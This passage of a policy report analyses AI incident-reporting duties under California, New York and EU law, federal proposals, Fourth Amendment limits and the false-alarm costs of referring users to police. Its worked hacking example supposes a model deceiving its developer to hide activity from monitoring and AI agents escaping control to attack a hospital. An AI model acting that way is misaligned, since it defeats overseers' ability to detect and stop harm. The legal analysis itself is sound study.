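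The words about human oversight may exclude much of the hacking that companies find. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people stepped in at a few points in each attempt. A developer could argue that the attackers exercised meaningful oversight, in which case even an attack of this kind that caused a billion dollars in damage might not have to be reported. The state could answer that approving a few steps is not meaningful oversight when AI agents do most of the work. Neither statute defines the term. The drafters were presumably thinking of AI that acts on its own, and it would be strange to exempt an attack because a hostile intelligence service supervised the AI closely.

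The clause on model weights is also narrow. If a foreign state stole the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this clause unless it resulted in death or bodily injury. SB 53's separate protections for whistleblowers use a broader definition that also includes theft resulting in property damage or loss.

The two states differ more on timing and recipients. A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, it has 72 hours to tell a new office in the Department of Financial Services, starting when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both laws require the developer to tell an appropriate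 authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so it does not require a developer to report a user who tells a chatbot that he will attack a school tomorrow.

Neither law requires much detail. The reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. A regulator can learn from this that something went wrong, but a company defending its network would need to know the attackers' methods and targets. However, according to the Office of Emergency Services page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, California runs its reporting portal through the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, so the reports may reach people who know what follow-up questions to ask. The portal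 also accepts reports from the public.

California and New York both exempt the reports from public-records requests and let officials share them with other agencies. Both states must publish anonymized summaries every year. California's first is due on January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's is due a year later. Until California publishes its first summary, the public has no official count of the incidents the state has reviewed.

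Although the reports are confidential, a victim can still sue over an incident that a company reported on time, because both laws leave existing rights and remedies intact. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that fails to report risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million in California. In New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The duty to report also covers smaller developers, but they do not face these penalties.

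The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 defined safety incidents much more broadly than the final version. It counted "unauthorized use of a frontier model" as a safety incident if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A hacking campaign that broke the company's terms of use could arguably have met that definition even if it hurt no one. The final version uses California's definition instead.

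### One hacking campaign under the three laws

Suppose a state-backed group uses a frontier model to try to break into 30 organizations, including an electricity company and a hospital. People choose the targets and approve the main steps. The developer notices, closes the accounts and warns the targets before the group gets into any of their systems.

The developer would probably not have to report this campaign under any of the three laws. The table shows how the answer changes with the facts. The EU column assumes that the model falls under Article 55 and that its developer has signed the code. New York's rules are those that apply from January 2027.

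| What happens | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer stops the campaign in time | No report | No report | No report |
| The hackers steal data from several companies | Probably a report within 5 days | No report | No report |
| The hospital's systems fail and one patient dies | Report within 10 days | No report, unless the death resulted from loss of control of the model | Same as California |
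| The attack does serious and irreversible damage to the power grid | Report within 2 days | Report within 15 days, but only if the attack meets the definition of catastrophic risk | Same test, 72 hours |
| The developer stops the campaign, but the model had deceived it to hide the activity | No report | Report within 15 days if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same test, 72 hours |

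The EU and the American states differ most over the patient's death. In the EU, one death is enough to require a report if the model's use led to it, even indirectly. In California and New York, one death caused by hackers who remained in control of the model meets none of the four definitions. If the AI agents had escaped the hackers' control and attacked the hospital on their own, the developer would find it much harder to argue that it need not report.

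If engineers reverse a blackout within hours, the damage to the grid may be serious without being irreversible, so the EU's two-day deadline might not apply, although the code's five-day deadline for cyberattacks probably would. The two states would require a report only if the damage exceeded $1 billion or more than 50 people were killed or seriously injured, and even then the developer could argue that the hackers were overseeing the AI.

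The last row provides the best argument that American law already covers some misuse caught before it causes harm. The clause on deception does not require the model to act on its own initiative, so it might apply if hackers instructed a model to hide its work from the developer's monitoring and the model did so, even if nobody was harmed. But the clause does not cover the more common trick, in which hackers deceive the model, for example by claiming to be security testers.

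All three laws also treat each incident separately. Gomez and colleagues compared SB 53 with the EU AI Act and found no way to add up related incidents that each fall below the threshold, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). A romance scam could do great damage across many victims without any one victim's loss being large enough to report.

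### Federal policy in the United States

The U.S. federal government has never had a general requirement that AI developers report malicious use. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came closest to a federal reporting system, but it mainly concerned how companies built their models. Developers of the most powerful models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required these reports every quarter.

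These reports could have shown the government that a model was good at hacking, but would not have shown that a particular group was using it to hack. The order came closer to covering misuse when it directed the department to propose that cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. These reports would still have depended on the model's potential uses and the customer's nationality, not on evidence of an attack.

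President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finalized its rule. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a center for sharing information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, so it relied on cooperation rather than a general duty to report. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. This early access helps officials prepare for what a model can do, but they can't use it to identify who will misuse the model later.

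Members of Congress have since proposed stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of frontier models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None is law, and none would override stricter state rules, including any in California's and New York's laws.

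These powers deal mostly with the model, while malicious use depends on the customer. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but this may not cover a model that gave a hacker the help he wanted. Its proposal to place government evaluators inside AI companies might do more, since an evaluator could hear about a foiled attack without waiting for a formal report. But unless the law also defined what the company had to disclose, what the government learned would depend on what the evaluator happened to see.

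### Proposals for a wider trigger

Several proposals would require reports of dangerous events even if they caused no harm. The most demanding is *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats to national security* (2025), by Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would have to write a "national security case," a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose unacceptable risks such as large-scale cyberattacks. Any event that weakened a claim in this document would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovery.

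Ortega's proposed agency could coordinate an emergency response, investigate with extensive access to the system and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. This last power addresses a weakness of voluntary threat reports, which other companies can ignore. He modeled the regime on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, which also require companies and laboratories to report some events that nearly caused harm.

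The stopped hacking campaign would count as an incident if the developer had claimed that its model could not give hackers substantial help. If the developer had claimed only that it would detect and stop such campaigns, closing the accounts in time would support that claim, and the company might have nothing to report. Because each developer writes its own case, it could reduce the number of incidents by claiming less. To prevent this, the agency would need to set minimum claims for every developer or approve each case itself.

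Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has published designs for broader but less intrusive reporting systems. In 2024 its researchers Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase argued for a hybrid system that combines mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. Their 2025 paper on mandatory reporting, Sidhu and colleagues note, treats near misses as incidents and proposes that every report include the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organizations affected, and the context. A hybrid system suits malicious use fairly well because victims often notice a scam before the developer does, though the mandatory part would still need a precise threshold for reporting.

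The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, offers a voluntary framework for reporting AI incidents across countries and industries. Its definition of an incident explicitly includes harm from the "use" of a system as well as from its malfunction, which avoids the ambiguity in the EU's wording. An event counts as an incident only if it has led to harm. An event that could plausibly lead to an incident, such as the foiled campaign, is an "AI hazard." A government could borrow this distinction and require urgent reports of incidents but only periodic summaries of hazards.

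The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

The main objection to a broad reporting trigger is that it could overwhelm the agency that receives the reports. Every request that a safety filter blocks could count as a near miss, and companies that fear penalties will report doubtful cases. Amazon, for example, sent NCMEC about a million reports that were unusable. Sidhu and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on what counts as a near miss, or whether repeated failures of the same kind are one incident or many. Without agreement on these questions, one company could file a single report and another could file ten thousand for identical misuse.

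This objection is strong against a duty to report all malicious use but much weaker against one limited to serious, organized operations. By October 2025, OpenAI had disclosed an average of about two networks a month. The true number is surely higher, but a specialized agency could manage even ten times as many from each leading developer. A law could also let a company file one report for a whole campaign and update it, as California and New York already allow for the incidents their laws cover.

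It matters who receives the reports, as well as how many there are. An office that supervises AI developers can judge whether a safeguard failed, but it may not know how to protect an electricity company from an intruder. A cybersecurity agency has the opposite strengths. For the foiled campaign, a single confidential report that both could read would probably be most useful, with technical details about the attack that the American state laws do not require.

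Developers also have more to lose from reporting a near miss than from reporting a disaster that is already public. A near-miss report reveals a weakness the government might never have discovered, and a plaintiff may later try to use it as evidence. The United States addresses this problem in aviation with a voluntary program. Pilots and others send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. An AI law could similarly bar the use of a timely report as evidence against the company that filed it, while still letting victims prove negligence by other means.

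## Privacy, false alarms and constitutional limits

In the United States, Congress can probably require AI companies to report threats they find, but it would have much more trouble requiring them to search for threats. The Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, applies to the government but not to private parties acting on their own. Under this rule, known as the private search doctrine, a company may read its users' conversations and give police what it finds, even if police would have needed a warrant to read them.

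Police may then repeat the company's search without a warrant, but only if they learn nothing beyond what the company already learned, as the legal blog Inside Privacy explains. In 2019, for example, Google's software matched 156 files in one account to known CSAM. Google's staff opened 31 of them, and the company sent all 156 to NCMEC. A detective in Virginia later opened at least three files that nobody had viewed. In *United States v. Lowers* (2026), the Fourth Circuit ruled that she had needed a warrant, even though Google's terms warned users that it might scan their files. The court upheld the conviction because police found the decisive evidence months later, by other means.

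Two other federal appeals courts agree with this approach and two do not, according to ZwillGen's *Fourth Circuit Clarifies Two Important Points for Providers* (2026). If staff at an AI company read one alarming exchange and sent police the user's whole chat history, police in much of the country would probably need a warrant to read the rest.

### Mandated reporting and mandated searching

The leading case on reporting duties is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Rosenow* (2022). In 2014, a money transfer company told Yahoo about ten users who were selling CSAM from the Philippines. Yahoo traced hundreds more accounts, including one belonging to a buyer, Carsten Rosenow. It reported them to NCMEC and met with the FBI. After his arrest, Rosenow argued that Yahoo and Facebook had searched his messages as agents of the government, because federal law allowed them to search and required them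 to report what they found.

The court disagreed, writing that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching." The CSAM statute does not require companies to search, so those that do are acting by choice. The court compared Yahoo to a hospital, which does not become a government agent by obeying a law that requires it to report child neglect.

The government can still turn a company into its agent without ordering a search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required railroads to test employees for drugs after major accidents and permitted tests in other situations. It held that the Fourth Amendment covered even the optional tests, because the government had removed the legal barriers to testing, barred railroads from bargaining away their right to test, and made clear that it wanted the tests and their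 results.

When no statute settles whether a company's search is private or governmental, the Ninth Circuit asks whether the government knew of and acquiesced in the search, and whether the company meant to help police or serve its own ends. A wish to prevent crime is not enough to make the search private. The court found Yahoo's search private because a manager testified that a reputation for harboring child abuse would hurt the company's brand and advertising business. It also found Facebook's search private, even though an FBI subpoena marked "child safety" had prompted it, because Facebook conducted the review under its own policy and not at the FBI's request. One of the three judges dissented on Yahoo because she considered its motives too closely tied to law enforcement.

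An AI company that scans for threats to protect its business could probably rely on *Rosenow*. Its position would be weaker if a statute fined it for missing threats it should have found, or protected it from lawsuits only if it scanned. Courts might then treat its scanning as a government search and exclude the evidence, which could make a dangerous person harder to convict.

### Why chatbot conversations may get more protection than bank records

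Banks already have duties like those some people want for AI companies. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires them to keep records of customers and transactions and to report transactions above certain amounts. The Supreme Court upheld it in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) identifies three features that helped the act survive: the government still needed legal process to see the records, the rules covered specific kinds of transactions, and the records had a clear connection to law enforcement.

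Two years later the Supreme Court held that customers had no reasonable expectation of privacy in bank records, because they had voluntarily given the information to the bank. If this "third-party doctrine" applied to chatbots, the Fourth Amendment would give their users little protection.

Courts have since limited the doctrine. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails stored by a provider. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court extended protection to the location records that phone companies collect, because those records reveal much about a person's life and nobody can carry a phone without creating them.

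The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. Police had obtained from Google the locations of phones near a robbed credit union, and the government argued that users had chosen to turn on Google's location service. The majority replied that people do not give up their privacy by doing "the ordinary things cell-phone users do." It compared the location history to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably see as their own even when Google stores them.

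A saved conversation with a chatbot resembles an email or a diary more than a canceled check, so there is a strong case for protecting it under *Chatrie*. But the question is not settled. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) found no federal decision on chatbot histories. Courts could also compare prompts to search queries. As the lawyer Fallon noted after *Chatrie*, Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2025 that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches.

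Investigators seem to assume that they need a warrant to get user data from AI companies. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) describes federal warrants for user data from OpenAI and xAI, and argues that the Stored Communications Act protects both prompts and answers. Police with a warrant can still get these conversations, and Best Lawyers reports that a federal judge in Manhattan refused to treat a defendant's chats with Claude as privileged.

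A user could challenge a reporting law by arguing that the compelled report is itself a search, because it gives the government private conversations without a warrant. *Rosenow* suggests that this argument would fail, but that decision predates *Chatrie*. A duty to report only imminent danger to life would be the safest, because *Chatrie* left the usual exception for emergencies intact. That exception would not support a duty to report ordinary fraud.

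### The incentive not to look

Companies can also avoid reporting by not looking, and de Mello Barreto warns that a duty limited to reporting could therefore discourage monitoring. He gives the example of Meta, which reports CSAM from public Facebook feeds but can't read messages on WhatsApp, where encryption is the default. AI companies could similarly move models onto users' devices, or use techniques that let a model compute on encrypted text.

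Google has already made a change of this kind. In 2018 it received 982 warrants for identifying phones near a crime scene, and in 2020 it received more than 11,000. In July 2025 it moved location histories from its servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. Pfefferkorn recommends that AI companies' lawyers learn from this. The change improved users' privacy, which makes it hard for a legislature to forbid such designs just because they also prevent detection.

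A reporting law would give AI companies only a limited incentive not to look for malicious use. They lose money and reputation when criminals use their products, and they already monitor without any general duty to do so. The law would more likely affect marginal decisions, such as whether to build a new detector for a type of threat that would bring legal obligations.

Requiring companies to look for malicious use would remove their incentive not to, but it would invite the constitutional challenge avoided in *Rosenow*. Negligence suits could also push companies to look, and The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, suggests that legislatures or courts may need to prevent this.

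A law modeled on the Bank Secrecy Act might require companies to keep conversations without reading them, and let police see them only with a warrant. But stored conversations allow new kinds of searches. In 2025, federal investigators knew a suspect only by an online username. They knew he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, so they got a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify who had typed the prompt. The investigators were looking for one person, but Pfefferkorn notes that the same method could produce a list of everyone who had entered a particular prompt.

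Another approach is to require companies to maintain, disclose and follow a policy on when they escalate threats, without imposing a general duty to monitor. The Social Science Research Council describes this proposal in its summary of *Between 988 and 911*, a report on violent planning in chatbots. A company could still adopt a weak policy, but customers and legislators would be able to see it.

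### How many referrals would be wrong

People who plan violence are rare, so even a very accurate system will mostly flag people who don't. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 of a chatbot's 1 billion users are planning violence. An automated filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then forward 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | People planning violence | Everyone else |
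|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| After the filter | 900 | About 1,000,000 |
| After human review | 810 | About 10,000 |

The company would refer about 10,810 people to the police, of whom 810 (7.5%) would be planning violence. It would miss another 190 people who were.

The result depends heavily on the filter. If it wrongly flagged only 0.01% of innocent users, about 1,000 of them would still be referred after review, and 45% of referrals would be correct. No AI company has published these error rates, so nobody outside the companies can say how many innocent people a duty to refer would affect.

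Penalizing companies for failing to report malicious users would lower the share of reports that are correct. Suppose wrongly reporting someone costs a company F, and failing to report a real attacker costs it S. If a user has probability p of being dangerous, the company saves money by reporting when p × S is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is above F / (F + S). With F at $1,000 and S at $9,000, the company reports users who are at least 10% likely to be dangerous. If a new fine raises S to $999,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%.

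In the example above, reviewers who feared such a fine might report 98% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones. The company would then report 72 more people who were planning violence and about 40,000 more who weren't, and only 1.7% of its reports would be correct. Some people would accept this to prevent one massacre. But police would have to find the 882 real cases among almost 51,000 reports, and they might reach a dangerous person later than with a shorter list.

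Immunity for mistaken reports has the same effect because it lowers F. American law already combines the two for CSAM. Companies can be fined for knowingly failing to report, and ZwillGen notes that they are generally immune for mistaken reports unless they acted with something like malice. This may be reasonable for images, which police can check by looking at them, but a remark about hurting someone is much harder to check.

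### What happened with banks and CSAM reports

Banks face similar incentives, since they risk penalties for missing suspicious activity and have legal protection when they report it. They filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. A 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, found that 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports. At the banks that tracked law enforcement follow-up, a median of 4% of reports led to any.

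The trade group wants lighter rules, and its 4% figure understates how useful the reports are, because investigators also search the database without contacting the bank. Still, most reports probably concern people who are never investigated. A warning about an attack next week has to be read within days, unlike a financial report, which can stay in a database until it becomes useful.

In *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, Giansante cites banks and health professionals to argue that no institution should set its own reporting standards when public safety is at risk. The comparison supports an outside standard more than it supports compulsory referrals, because American state laws differ even for therapists, who know their patients. According to Lawfare, 29 states impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 only permit disclosure, and four do neither.

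A mistaken report can do serious harm even when police clear the person. In 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the photographs, and the company closed his account and reported him, as Kashmir Hill described in *The New York Times* in 2022. Police obtained his data with warrants and concluded that he had committed no crime. The investigator could not reach him by phone or email because he had lost both with his Google account, which Google refused to restore.

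Correct reports can also harm the wrong people. In *Lowers*, Google was right about the files, but police traced the upload to a house where a couple lived with children aged eight and 13. Police searched the house, seized ten devices and found nothing, because the user was an older son who had moved away. The report had also sat unread for about six months in a sheriff's office in the wrong county. If a report concerned a threat of violence, a delay that long could make it worthless.

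### Civil-liberties objections

The most common objection is that people will stop discussing sensitive subjects. In December 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, compared chat logs to a handwritten diary and warned that without privacy protections people would hesitate to use AI to learn, express themselves or seek help. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, argues in the Epoch Times article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* that constant screening would discourage legitimate conversations about history, literature, terrorism and mental health.

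Since companies already screen conversations, a law might reduce this effect if users knew exactly what could lead to a report. De Mello Barreto suggests limiting automated scanning to specific signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons or hack critical infrastructure. A novelist or a student would have little to fear from such a narrow rule. But it would not have covered the Tumbler Ridge attacker, and extending it to ordinary threats of violence would bring back most of the ambiguity that worries Neilson.

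Neilson also fears that police will get conversations for which they would otherwise need a judge's permission, and that companies will send them doubtful cases to avoid penalties. Bill C-34 sets no penalty for failing to notify police, so he overstates what it does, but his concern would apply fully to a mandatory version. According to the Charter Statement that Canada's justice minister tabled in the House of Commons in October, a law authorizing a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary.

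A law could come closer to meeting that test by letting a company send only the passages its staff had read and requiring police to get a warrant for anything else. De Mello Barreto would ban bulk transfers of conversations the system had not flagged, and require companies to delete collected data after a fixed period unless a warrant required them to keep it. These limits would protect most users well, but they would not help someone whose joke was in the passage the company sent.

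A mistaken referral can do the most harm to people in a mental health crisis, because an unexpected visit from armed police can frighten them or turn violent. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), which favors a wider American reporting duty, accepts that legislators must address the risk of police visits, a concern OpenAI has also raised. It also argues that experts, rather than companies, should screen harmful content. *Between 988 and 911* proposes limiting referrals to threats that are credible, specific and imminent, and suggests 988, the American crisis line, as a possible source of support in other cases. This is a good approach for people who are a danger only to themselves, but it is less helpful when someone is suicidal and also threatens others, and a company must choose between a counselor and the police based only on a transcript.

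Many users expect any reporting system to grow. Futurism quoted critics of OpenAI's police referrals who pointed out that technology companies have expanded surveillance before under pressure from governments and the public. De Mello Barreto would bar police from using the data for anything except preventing catastrophic harm, even if they came across evidence of other crimes. He also proposes that independent boards review monitoring and that users have a right to sue if their data is improperly accessed or shared. These rules would make it harder to expand the system quietly, though a later legislature could repeal them.

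He also argues more broadly for legislation because, without clear rules, companies may hand over more than they have to when officials ask informally. A reporting law could also specify what companies must not report.

Expanding a reporting duty is most dangerous under repressive governments. China already requires providers to report illegal use, which can include political speech. A company that has built a system to report users to one government will find it harder to tell another that it can't do the same. A democratic country could require reports only to its own police and only about people within its borders, and forbid companies to send the same reports abroad. This would protect users from misuse of that country's law, but it wouldn't stop another government from passing a broader one. This risk is therefore a reason to keep the reporting system small and to hold as little data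 as possible.

### Incident reports without user data

Most of these objections concern referrals. If a company tells a regulator that a group used its model to attack several hospitals, the report can describe the methods and targets without including names or conversations. Police would then have no user to visit, and because no private conversation is exposed, users would have little basis for a Fourth Amendment challenge. Such a report also gives people little reason to censor themselves and does little to help a government find dissidents.

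Companies still have an incentive not to look for misuse, because they can't report an operation they never noticed. But a regulator can ask how a company detects misuse without asking about any particular user. It should also want companies to investigate tips from outside. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

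False alarms would also continue, but a mistaken incident report mainly wastes officials' time.

Some privacy risk remains even if reports omit names. A company may need to keep logs of what users did to investigate an incident, and police could seek those logs with a warrant. A detailed description of a small operation might also identify the person behind it. A law could reduce both risks by setting a deadline for deleting the logs and letting the company leave out details the regulator doesn't need.
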